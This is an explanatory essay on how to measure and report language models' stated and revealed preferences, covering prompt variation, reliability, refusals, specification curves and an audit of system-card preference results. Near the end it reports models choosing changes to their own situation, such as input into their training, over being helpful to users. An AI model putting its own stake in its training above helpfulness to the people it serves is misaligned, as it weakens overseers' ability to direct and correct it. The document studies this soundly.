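*Mind the Gap* compares what it calls stated and revealed preferences across 24 models, and varies whether a model can avoid taking sides. Stated preferences are a ranking of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, based on direct questions about which of two values the model prefers. Revealed preferences are a ranking of the same values based on the model's choices in 3,000 described dilemmas.

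Llama 3.1 405B's rankings from the two tasks correlated at about 0.2 when it had to choose an option in both. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions. Neutral answers don't count toward the ranking, so allowing them removed comparisons in which the model had little preference.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to near zero or below for many models. This does not show that their choices contradict their stated values, because neutral answers leave too few comparisons to rank the values reliably. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that answers "depends" to 95% of the direct questions leaves only six pairs to rank them from, and these can involve at most 12 of the values. Neutral answers in the dilemmas reduce the number of usable comparisons in the same way.

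A researcher could report that Llama's stated values predict its choices well or poorly, depending on which answers the model is allowed to give. The rate at which a model chooses the neutral answer is often more informative. On the direct questions, the 24 models chose it between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

### Two readings of the disagreement

The methods may measure different things. A rating measures how good the model considers an option by itself, a choice measures what the model would give up for it, and a ramp measures how large a downside the model would accept for it. People, too, can rate honesty highly and still lie to protect a friend. If so, each result could be sound, and the mistake is using one name for all of them.

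The other reading is that the model has little stable preference to measure and orders the options in response to cues in each task's design.

Random noise alone doesn't account for Hung's results. Based on the published variances, a model's distinctive profile under one method with five repeats would reproduce at about 0.77 if the researcher repeated that method, but at only 0.096 under a new one. The methods may measure different things, which would explain this pattern, but a response bias is repeatable too, as with Haiku's 600 perfectly consistent yes votes.

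Noise can still make two methods appear to disagree more than they do. If R₁ and R₂ are the methods' reliabilities, meaning the correlations each would have with a repeat of itself, then

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews a study by Ren and colleagues in which models' self-reports correlated at an average of 0.47 with their comparisons between experiences. The underlying correlation would be 0.86 if the two methods had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, but 0.49 if both reliabilities were 0.95. A researcher therefore has to repeat each method to estimate its reliability before interpreting a modest correlation.

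Across the 42 models in that study, agreement between the measures rose with capability. This is some evidence that the methods measure something in common, at least in stronger models. But the same trend could appear if the measures were more reliable in those models, even if the underlying agreement stayed the same.

Low correlations can also come from comparing measures that weren't meant to match. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares a new questionnaire for language models with a standard human personality test. The largest correlation between their scales was 0.53, and none was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The comparison covered only 25 models and the scales were built around different traits, so these results don't favour either reading.

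*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for states that people attribute to a model, and they suit preferences well. Changes in the state should shift independent indicators together, the state should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and training that changes it should also change the model's internal representations and behaviour, not only the tone of its writing. A preference that passes all three would be hard to dismiss as a product of the questionnaire. If every method gave repeatable results that predicted nothing outside that method, it would be more likely that the methods were producing the results.

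### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute ran one of the more direct tests in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They measured five unnamed frontier models' preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations, then looked for those preferences in separate queries that never told the model to act on them. Preferences measured by pairwise choices and by direct ranking correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

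| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Division of $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusals to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for an entity | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, the opposite in one, no clear relation in two |
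| Success on longer tasks with tools | No significant relation in any model |

The measured preferences are strongly linked to the model's advice, but giving advice is similar to answering the original question. A model that names an entity as its favourite and then recommends donating to it has done nearly the same task twice. The refusals are stronger evidence because the model did not have to express a preference to refuse.

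The effects on accuracy were very small. In one of the two models where accuracy rose with preference, it went from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. For the longer tasks, Slama and colleagues tested only ten entities with five runs per task and entity, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh such preferences, or that the preferences are learned associations with little influence on behaviour. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

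The results are consistent with the view that a stated preference can be real but affect only some of a model's behavior. In these models, stated preferences predict what the model will recommend, but they give a user little reason to expect the quality of its work to depend on who benefits.

Another approach attaches consequences to the choice. In *Mind the Gap*, the "revealed" preferences come from dilemmas the model only reads about. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to using the term for hypothetical cases like these. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to have circular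 ones (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

This is evidence that there is something stable to measure, at least for everyday tasks. But the model still states its choice before doing the work, so the first step resembles an ordinary forced choice and is subject to the same biases. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models and corrected for them. They did not test whether the same models' stated preferences predicted these choices.

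Neither reading seems right for every preference. Preferences among donation recipients agreed between two methods and predicted advice, while preferences about most of the outcomes in Hung's study, which concern the model itself, did not carry over between methods. This difference may come partly from the subject and partly from the methods, because a pairwise choice and a direct ranking are much more alike than a forced choice and a ramp. Testing both kinds of option with the same unrelated methods could show which matters more.

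### A procedure for testing the main claim

Few teams can run 38 methods, but most can test their main claim with one more method and one realistic context.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, such as "The model prefers the money to the car", and decide in advance which results would count as agreement. The direction of the preference is the natural first test, because shares, ratings and thresholds have different scales.
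2. Choose a method that does not resemble the first. After a forced choice, the model could rate each option separately, or choose a task and then have to carry it out. Asking it to predict its own forced choice adds almost nothing, as the correlation of 0.99 in Hung's study shows.
3. Keep the options and the model version the same. Use several wordings in each method and balance the order and labels in both, so that a difference between methods is not just a difference between two prompts.
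4. Put the original question into the context in which people will use the model, or the likeliest one if there are several. Write the lines that set the context in several ways too, and compare the change between contexts with the spread between paraphrases.
5. Repeat each method from the start to estimate its reliability before interpreting a low correlation.
6. Run a separate version with a neutral answer and record how often the model chooses it. Count refusals separately, since a refusal and a neutral answer may have different causes.

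If all the results agree, the claim can cover the methods and contexts tested, but not every use of the model, because one extra context is not a random sample of contexts. A comparison is inconclusive if its interval is too wide to show a direction.

If the results disagree, the researcher should narrow the claim instead of averaging them. Chetvergov and colleagues do this when their data don't support a claim across several methods. Suppose the model takes the money in 80% of forced choices but rates the car higher on average, and takes the money in only 35% of choices when writing a consumer article. If the intervals are narrow enough to establish all three directions, "The model prefers the money" is not a fair summary. The researcher can still write that the model usually takes the money when it has to choose between the two with no other task, rates the car higher when it rates each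 separately, and usually picks the car when writing a consumer article.

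## Writing the published entry

Narrowing a claim helps readers only if they can also see the figures behind it. Those figures belong in the entry, the part of a value report that covers one measured preference. Many published studies omit some of them. *GYROval* reviews fourteen instruments for measuring values in language models and finds repeatability statistics for only three.

### What an entry needs and why

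| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact options and the elicitation method | "Prefers money to cars" covers far more than the model answered |
| Prompt set | Every wording and format, how the researcher chose them, and when | Readers can judge whether the prompts ask the same question and whether the result extends to others |
| Answers per prompt | The number for each wording and option order | Without repeats, sampling variation looks like prompt variation |
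| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, reasoning setting, system instructions, dates | A later version under the same name may answer differently |
| Balanced estimate | The choice share averaged over orders and labels | Neither option gains from its position |
| Response bias | Its size and direction for each balanced feature | A balanced 50% can come from a model that always picks the first option |
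| Spread | The standard deviation between wordings, and the lowest and highest share | The average may not describe any single wording |
| Interval | Its limits, and whether it covers repeats, wordings or both | The eight-wording data give 95% intervals from 0.08 to 0.79 wide, depending on what they cover |
| Sign stability | The number of wordings on each side of one half | An average above one half can include wordings that reverse the choice |
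| Unusable answers | Refusals, unreadable replies and errors, by prompt and by model | Dropping them changes what the percentage is a percentage of |
| Other methods and contexts | The result of each, or "not tested" | Readers may otherwise assume that the preference is general |

Researchers often report an interval without saying what it covers. *New Report*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that benchmark reports may conflate different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. A bare "± 4 points" makes both mistakes possible, because readers can't tell whether it accounts for changes in prompt wording.

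Researchers who publish a model's answers to individual questions should also repeat the whole run. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, judge which of two models answered each of 500 prompts better. Running the same set-up again moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly cancelled in the total.

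These were judgments of quality, but a preference report that prints an average beside hundreds of individual choices has the same problem. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative set-ups in advance and publishing, for each, the change in the average and the share of individual outcomes that changed. Rerunning a set-up unchanged and reporting the same two figures shows how much of the change is noise. Each set-up needs its own rerun, because the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%.

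### A worked entry

This entry uses the eight-wording data from the earlier sections, with further invented details where the entry needs them. The sentence for the summary page is:

> Across these eight wordings, Model M chose $3,000 over a car in 64% of answers on average. The share ranged from 34% to 90%, and the model chose the car more often in two of the wordings.

The table row gives the main figures:

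| Choice | Average share for the money | 95% interval for the average over wordings | Lowest and highest share | Wordings favouring the money | Order bias | Unusable calls | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 or a car | 64% | 47–81% | 34–90% | 6 of 8 | 0.12 toward the first option | 24 of 424 | Ratings inconclusive |

The technical note contains everything another team needs to check the result:

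- Claim: in a forced choice with no other task, Model M chose $3,000 over a car more often in these eight wordings.
- Prompt set: volunteers wrote 400 versions of the question. Two reviewers accepted 320 of them as the same question, and a program drew eight at random. The team fixed the list on 3 August 2026, before the first run, and publishes the full text of each prompt.
- Answers: 50 usable answers per wording, 25 in each option order, 400 in all.
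- Model and settings: Model M, version of 15 July 2026, temperature 1, reasoning off, no system instructions. The calls ran on 4 August 2026.
- Balanced estimate: 0.64, or a stance z of 0.28.
- Response bias: b = 0.12 toward the first option. The model took the money in 140 of 200 answers when it came first and 116 of 200 when it came second. The first option always had the label A, so b combines position and label.
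- Spread: the shares were 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.54, 0.40 and 0.34. The standard deviation between wordings is 0.19 after removing sampling noise.
- Interval: 0.47 to 0.81 for the average over all 320 accepted wordings. It allows for the choice of wordings and for repeated answers, but not for other methods, contexts or model versions. The interval for one new wording is 0.16 to 0.95.
- Sign stability: six of eight wordings favour the money. Taken singly, four clearly favour the money, one clearly favours the car, and three are unclear.
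- Unusable answers: 18 refusals and six unreadable replies in 424 calls. Fourteen refusals came under the wording with the lowest share and four under the next lowest. The team repeated these calls until each order had 25 usable answers. Counting all 24 for the car would give an average of 0.62, and counting them for the money 0.67. Neither changes which option leads in any wording.
- Other methods and contexts: when the model rated each option separately from 0 to 10, the money scored 0.3 points higher, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.0. The team did not test a deployment context.

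A team that had used only the first wording could have published a much firmer result from the same model.

| | Single-prompt entry | Eight-wording entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model M prefers $3,000 to a car | Model M chose $3,000 over a car more often in these wordings |
| Share for the money | 90% | 64% |
| 95% interval | 82–98% | 47–81% |
| What the interval covers | Repeated answers to one wording | Repeated answers and the choice of wording |

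The single-prompt figures are correct for that wording. But a second team using the last wording would report that Model M prefers the car, in 66% of answers with an interval from 53% to 79%. Readers would see two apparently significant and contradictory findings about one model, with nothing in either entry to explain the difference.

### Wording the claim by its stability

The verb in the claim should depend on how well the result holds up. The table gives one workable set of rules for a claim about option A. The researcher starts at the top and uses the first row whose conditions the data meet.

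| Wording | Conditions |
|---|---|
| "No stable preference" | The response bias b is larger than the stance z in absolute value, or at least a quarter of the wordings clearly favour each option |
| "Prefers A" | At least 20 randomly drawn wordings, at least 90% of which favour A. The whole interval for the average over wordings lies above one half, an unrelated method gives the same direction, and A still leads if every unusable answer counts against it |
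| "Chose A more often in these wordings" | The whole interval for the tested wordings alone lies above one half, and A still leads if every unusable answer counts against it |
| "Inconclusive" | Any other result |

The worked entry belongs in the third row. The first row doesn't apply because the entry's bias of 0.12 is smaller than its stance of 0.28, and only one wording in eight clearly favours the car. The entry doesn't qualify for "prefers" because there are too few wordings, only 75% of them favour the money, the interval for the average includes one half, and the ratings are inconclusive. The interval for the eight tested wordings runs from 0.60 to 0.68, which is enough to support a claim about those wordings.

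A team that has tried only one method can still write "prefers A in forced choices" if the other conditions hold. The share belongs in the same sentence because "prefers" doesn't express strength. "Indifferent" needs separate evidence because it doesn't mean the same as "no stable preference".

Chetvergov and colleagues state such limits explicitly by listing, for each kind of result, a claim it supports and a tempting one it does not. For example, a high rating supports "The model endorsed that response in isolation", but not the prediction that the model will choose that response over another. If a scoring program detects the value "security" in a model's text, that supports the claim that this program found it there, but not that the model has security as a trait.

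All the cut-offs in the table are conventions. For example, a result of 18 wordings out of 20 meets the 90% rule for sign stability, even though its 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. A stricter team could require 95% confidence that at least 90% of all wordings favour A, which would take 29 random wordings that all favour A. Either rule is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

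Cut-offs can also separate nearly identical results. Chetvergov and colleagues required at least 80% usable answers in each of four collections of situations. The instruction-tuned models Granite 4.1 8B and Llama 3 8B showed almost the same link between ratings and choices (0.181 and 0.178). Only Granite's result counts as supported, probably because Llama's usable answers fell below 80% in at least one collection. Chetvergov and colleagues still report Llama's figure, marked as an estimate that did not meet every criterion. Reporting it is better than leaving it out because readers can then apply a different cut-off.

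Hung committed to publishing two versions of the main result whether or not they agreed, one with all 15 outcomes and one that left out four outcomes poorly suited to a method. The share of model-specific variance that depends on the method was 87.6% in the first version and 77.7% in the second. Hung recorded this commitment in the study's repository before the main run, and acknowledges that doing so is weaker than registering it with an outside body.

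### Refusals and unreadable answers

Researchers often drop refusals before calculating a choice share. Suppose a model takes the money in 36 of 100 calls, takes the car in 24 and refuses in 40. Without the refusals, researchers can report a 60% majority for the money (36 of 60 answers), even though the model took it in only 36% of all calls and refused more often.

If the model had a choice in mind each time it refused, the money's true share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. But it may not have had one, so the safest report gives all three shares: 36% money, 24% car and 40% refused. Dropping refusals also distorts comparisons between models. If a second model never refused and took the money in 55 of 100 calls, its share would be 55% against the first model's 60%. It would appear less inclined to take the money, although it took it in 55% of all calls and the first model did so in only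 36%.

Refusals are rarely spread evenly across prompts. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined tests for bias against groups of people, where researchers also commonly discard refusals. They asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and described the person as either American or North Korean. All the refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

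Putting the refusals back into the scored data did not reveal this difference. Seven scoring tools, including word lists and language-model judges, rated one response at a time, and most of those that could distinguish biased from unbiased text rated a polite refusal as unbiased. On one tool, the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores fell from 2.16 to 1.95, which made the model appear less biased against the group it refused more often. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately, alongside the scores for completed answers. The equivalent in a preference report is a refusal rate for each prompt and each model.

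The technical note should also explain how refusals were detected. Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set contained a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the first version of the filter did not recognise. If those 20 had been counted as ordinary answers, the ratio between the two refusal rates would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Llama 3.1 8B also caused a similar imbalance in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), in which models answered a survey related to abortion while playing people of different backgrounds. It was again the only model to refuse outright, and it failed to complete at least one of three runs for 75.0% of the characters whose race was "Other", compared with 8.1% of the White characters. The overall refusal rate of 8 to 10% per run did not show this difference.

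Dropping whole questions creates a different problem, because the questions that models refuse may be the most contested. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' answers with a European survey and excludes questions that at least one model refused completely from its main analysis. These included the two that people most often declined to answer, one on their left–right position and one on whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

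"Unusable" should also be broken down by cause:

- In Hung's study, Hermes 3 gave usable answers to 37.1% of calls but refused only 1.3%. Most of the rest were malformed, and 32.4% of its replies had reached the length limit, which a researcher can raise.
- In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, a rule flagged 121 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers as refusals. In 118 of them the model had discussed the dilemma but declined to place it on a numerical scale.
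- Phi-3 Medium gave Chetvergov and colleagues no usable ratings or choices at all, yet a usable answer to every request for free text. Its missing results reflect the answer format and are no evidence that it lacks preferences.
- Some replies contain a disclaimer followed by an answer. Kashif and colleagues suggest a separate category for these, because in their data disclaimers were more common for Americans and refusals for North Koreans.

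The share of usable answers also depends on the elicitation method. Hung's request for an exchange rate produced 71.9% usable answers, compared with 92.3% for the ramp with costs described in words. Huang found the largest response biases in configurations that refused less than 1% of the time, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that the remaining answers are sound.

A chart makes it easy to see whether some wordings have more missing answers than others. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) plots the percentage of missing answers for each model under each experimental condition, and in one chart adds a line at 10%. A preference report can plot the same percentage for each model under each wording.

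### Displays and what they can hide

The simplest display is a dot for each wording on a scale from 0 to 1, with a line at one half. For the worked entry, it would show six dots above the line and two below, which readers grasp faster than a standard deviation. A bar through each dot can show its sampling interval. Without the bars, a share based on five answers looks as reliable as one based on 50. Each dot also averages over option orders, so a model that always picks the first option would have every dot on the line. Plotting each wording twice, once per order, and joining the two points makes this bias visible.

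For a ranking of many options, an interval plot marks each option's rank with a point and shows with a bar how much that rank varies when the researcher resamples the wordings. These bars can be long even when scores barely change. When Yorke reran the unchanged judge, the score of the model under test stayed within about one point, but its place among 28 models was 11th, then 7th, then 11th again, because several other models had nearly the same score. Ranks don't show whether neighbouring options are practically tied or far apart.

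Overlapping bars can mislead too, because the same wording may raise or lower two options together without changing their order. An entry that claims one option ranks above another therefore needs to give, beside the plot, the percentage of resamples in which that order holds.

The specification curve shows which choices produced which results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed it in *Specification Curve* (2015) for analyses of a single dataset, where researchers can defend many different decisions about which cases to exclude or what to adjust for. The researcher lists every combination of decisions that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. The upper panel of the plot shows the results from lowest to highest, and marks beneath each result show the decisions behind it.

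Their example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable analyses, whose estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the direction the original study predicted, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. The marks showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of decisions.

In a preference report, each column can be a prompt. Here is a small version for the worked entry, with invented features:

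| Share for the money | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "choose" | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | | |
| Contains "prefer" | | | | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| Question before options | ● | | | | ● | ● | ● | |
| Options before question | | ● | ● | ● | | | | ● |

The marks for the four wordings with "choose" cluster at the low end, averaging about 0.50, while the four with "prefer" average about 0.79. The position of the question changes the result by only 0.05. The reviewers accepted the two verbs as equivalent, and this pattern is a reason to reconsider that decision.

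The difference could still be due to chance. Simonsohn and colleagues test a whole curve by shuffling the data many times and recalculating every result, and the same approach works here on a smaller scale. There are 70 ways to assign the two verbs to eight wordings, four each, and four of them (6%) give a difference at least this large. A researcher who has looked at several features should treat the difference as a reason to run new wordings with each verb, not as a finding.

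A specification curve can mislead because its sorted results always rise from left to right, even if every prompt has the same true share. Sampling variation alone can make the slope look steep, so each point needs its own interval.

Large curves also have to leave out some estimates or take up a lot of space. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 highest and 50 lowest estimates with a random 200 of the others, so the extremes are a third of the points in their figure but only 6% of the full set. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) splits 960 combinations across six figures, which makes comparisons between figures harder.

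Judging by eye which feature matters is unreliable when features occur together. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports 4,392 analyses by AI agents of a question about immigration and welfare, and estimates the effect of each decision while adjusting for the others. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country made a positive conclusion much less likely (an odds ratio of 0.11), while measuring it by new arrivals made one more likely (an odds ratio of 5.3).

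A curve can't show whether the variations in it were reasonable to include. For example, a curve of 60 prompts that all share one slanted phrase would look reassuringly flat. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that researchers will continue to disagree about which variations are reasonable.

### When readers want one number

A minister, journalist or customer may want a single number. The entry can give them one as long as it includes the range, as in "64%, and between 34% and 90% depending on the wording". The range adds only a few words, and a journalist who copies the sentence will copy the range too.

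Without the range, a reader can't tell whether the model takes the money about two times in three however the question is worded, or whether the wording largely determines the answer. A second report of 45% for the same model would also look like an error or a change in the model, whereas the range would show that it is an unsurprising result from another wording.

A single number also suggests a precision that value scores often lack. In *GYROval*, changes such as the model's assigned role or the topic of the scenarios could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, though the order of the models stayed largely the same. Such a test could be used to compare fairly reliably which of two models leans further in one direction, but either model's score would mean little without a description of the questions.

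If a page has room for only one cell, a verbal summary is better than a percentage. "More often the money, depending on wording" leaves out the percentage, but it doesn't lead readers to expect the model to choose the money 64% of the time with their own prompt.

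## Checking a value profile that someone else has published

Few published reports contain every item an entry needs, so readers often have to work out what the available figures support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a good report to practise on. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic repeated its preference tests under several framings and published results that complicate its headline figures.

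### The task ranking

Anthropic measured preferences among 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Most resemble everyday requests, such as coding or editing, but 430 are more unusual, including harmful requests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview two tasks at a time and had it complete the one it preferred. The comparisons ran for 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records so far. Anthropic then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The gap between two tasks' scores predicts how often the model would choose one over the other.

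If every task took part once per round, the tournament compared 90,000 of the 6.5 million possible pairs. The order of nearly 99% of pairs is therefore predicted from the scores, because the model was never asked to compare them.

The standard prompt told the model that the choice was entirely its own. Anthropic also tried five other framings. One was a casual paraphrase that did not ask the model to carry out the task it chose, and another described a shared queue in which other agents would complete the leftover tasks. The other three asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Scores from different framings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, except that the "most helpful" ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking by preference. Anthropic concludes that the preferences are "relatively robust to rewording", but that what the model wants to do diverges from what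 it considers most helpful.

Each of the five changes the question as well as the wording, because a person with settled views could answer it differently from the standard prompt. People say they would rather write a novel than file a tax return, but choose the tax return when they actually have to finish one of them. Someone who knows a colleague will do the leftover task is freer to choose the pleasant one. The correlations therefore mix the effect of new wording with the effect of a new question. A correlation of 0.89 is more impressive when the question has also changed, but the test doesn't show how far the ranking moves when only the wording changes.

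### What a correlation of 0.73 permits

The correlation determines roughly how many pairs reverse. If the scores under two framings are roughly jointly normal (both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relation between them), the share of pairs that change order is

share reversed = arccos(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. This gives 15% of pairs for a correlation of 0.89, 24% for 0.73 and 34% for 0.48. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50%. With 3,600 tasks, 24% is more than 1.5 million pairs.

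The table gives the chance that a pair changes order, depending on how far apart the two tasks were under the first framing.

| Gap between the tasks, in standard deviations of the scores | Correlation 0.89 | Correlation 0.73 | Correlation 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 42% |
| 1 | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 7% | 22% |
| 3 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 12% |

Claims about opposite ends of the list are therefore safe. The 20 highest tasks include help with ethical dilemmas, and the 20 lowest include revenge and sabotage. If the scores followed a bell curve, the two groups' averages would be nearly six standard deviations apart, so a change of framing would almost never reverse their order.

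Which tasks make the top 20 is much less certain. On the same assumption, only about five would stay in the top 20 under a framing that correlated at 0.73, and about ten at 0.89. These numbers are rough because a bell curve often fits worst at the ends of a list. Anthropic uses the top 20 to report that Mythos Preview favours tasks about AI introspection and invented languages. Its follow-up experiments are better evidence for the preference for invented languages. The model favoured inventing music or ecological systems as much as inventing languages, and favoured the language task significantly less when it was only to write a simple vocabulary list. Anthropic reads this as a preference for complexity and novelty.

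The harmful tasks may also make the ranking look steadier than it is for ordinary tasks. Suppose 5% of the tasks are harmful and score four standard deviations below the rest under both framings. An overall correlation of 0.80 would then mean a correlation of only 0.65 among the ordinary tasks, and 28% of pairs of ordinary tasks would change order instead of 20%. Anthropic doesn't give a separate correlation for ordinary tasks.

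Noise has the opposite effect. With fifty comparisons against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about 0.28 in log-odds. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, two runs with the same prompt would correlate at only about 0.93 and disagree on 12% of pairs. Noise would then account for most of the 15%. After correcting for it, the framings would reverse about 9% to 21% of pairs instead of 15% to 24%. A second run with the standard prompt would have measured the noise directly, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

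The result for "most helpful" is better supported. Correcting its value of 0.48 for the same amount of noise raises it only to 0.52, well below the other framings. A reader can accept that the two rankings differ, but "what the model wants" is Anthropic's interpretation of choices made under one prompt.

### One headline from four framings

Anthropic also asked whether Mythos Preview would give up some helpfulness in exchange for changes to its situation that it had suggested in interviews, such as input into its training. The model chose between a scenario in which Anthropic made such a change and one in which the model was helpful or avoided harm. Anthropic wrote six versions of each proposed change. It also wrote six scenarios for each kind of alternative, with five rephrasings of each scenario.

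In the headline result, Mythos Preview chose the change over a minor act of helpfulness, such as saving a user several hours, 83% of the time. The default prompt used for this result opens with "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team". A neutral framing omitted this sentence, and another framing warned that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

| Framing | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
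|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| Welfare team (default) | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| Warning about training | 91% | 90% | 57% |

The first column corrects a probable error in Anthropic's text. Anthropic gives 83% for the welfare-team framing in one paragraph and 91% two paragraphs later, where it also writes that the rate "rises" to 83% with the warning. The figures for the other two models rise in the order shown, so the two numbers were probably swapped. Anthropic's text gives no result for a fourth framing, about preferences for future Claude models.

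The neutral prompt would have given a headline figure of 59%, a much weaker preference. Anthropic correctly observes that the order of the models never changes, but the gaps between them also depend on the framing. Opus 4.6 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 7 points under the neutral prompt and by 35 under the default, while Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 12 points under the neutral prompt to 3 under the default. Without an interval, a reader can't tell whether a 3-point lead is more than chance.

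Anthropic also reports a flip rate, the percentage of answers that disagree with the model's own majority when it faces the same choice 30 times in different wordings and option orders. Mythos Preview's flip rate was 8%. A model that answered at random would score about 43% rather than 50%, because even random answers produce a majority. An average of 8% could mean that nearly every choice was slightly unstable, or that about a fifth of the choices were answered at random and the rest unanimously.

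The 30 versions probably combine the six wordings of the proposed change with five wordings of the alternative. If so, the flip rate covers rewordings of the options but not of the question around them. That would explain why the flip rate is 8% while the neutral and default framings differ by 24 points. In that case, the flip rate doesn't show that the 83% is stable, because the test left out the larger source of variation. Anthropic warns that the rates reflect both the model and the context of the question.

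This section of the card is better than many published studies because it uses rephrased scenarios and varied option orders, and gives results under several framings. An auditor would still ask for the following.

| Missing from the preference results | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Full text of the prompts | Whether the framings ask the same question, and whether others can repeat the test |
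| A second run with the standard prompt | How much of the change between framings is noise |
| Order bias in the task ranking | Whether the model favours the first task it reads |
| Refusals, especially when both tasks are harmful | Which comparisons the scores leave out |
| Intervals for the percentages and correlations in the text | Whether small differences between models are real |

### Later system cards

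Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) used the same kind of tournament but omitted the correlations between framings and the flip rate from its preference results. Anthropic describes the card's welfare assessment as streamlined. The card still includes some tests of variation in another part, where automated interviewers questioned the model about its circumstances. They held 40 interviews on each of 41 questions, in varied styles, and some tried to push the model toward a positive or negative view.

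The newer card improves on one weakness of the task ranking. In the Mythos Preview results, difficult tasks also tended to be novel and complex, so a preference for difficulty was hard to separate from a preference for novelty. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differ in only one property. The model preferred tasks of medium difficulty, a pattern that a single correlation can miss.

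Anthropic also reframed the welfare choices to distinguish changes that affect only the current conversation's copy of the model from changes that affect all copies. Sonnet 5 accepted changes to all copies more often. A difference between these rates and the 83% for Mythos Preview doesn't show that the models differ, because the questions changed too.

Summaries deserve the same scrutiny as figures. The executive summary lists Sonnet 5's greater willingness to trade helpfulness for such changes among behaviours "not seen in previous models", but the caption under the results describes that willingness as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's.

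### Prompts that differ on purpose

Some evaluations, such as OpenAI's political-bias evaluation of October 2025 and Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation of November 2025, deliberately vary the political slant of their prompts to test whether the model treats both sides equally well. A request to explain why gun control saves lives and a request to explain why it fails are not paraphrases, and a fair-minded writer would answer them differently.

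The difference between slants is the result being reported, so an auditor should not treat it as prompt variation. The auditor should, however, check whether wording could explain it. Suppose a model refuses 4% of left-leaning requests and 9% of right-leaning ones. If rewording the right-leaning requests without changing their slant moves their refusal rate between 3% and 10%, the 5-point gap could come from the phrasing. If the rate stays between 8% and 10%, the slant is a more likely explanation. Using many topics reduces the effect of phrasing only if the phrasing differs at random. If the requests from one side are consistently angrier, the difference in tone will not average out.

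Equal treatment is also weak evidence of which policies a model would choose. A model could answer both requests equally well and still pick the same party's proposal in every forced choice.

### What official guidance asks

None of the main guidance documents explains how to measure or report a model's preferences, but their advice on uncertainty is useful because much of it applies to any repeated test.

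*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most explicit about the gap. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways and would include most preference tests. For the capability tests it covers, the guidance recommends several trials per question, intervals or standard errors, and a record of every setting that the evaluators tried and discarded.

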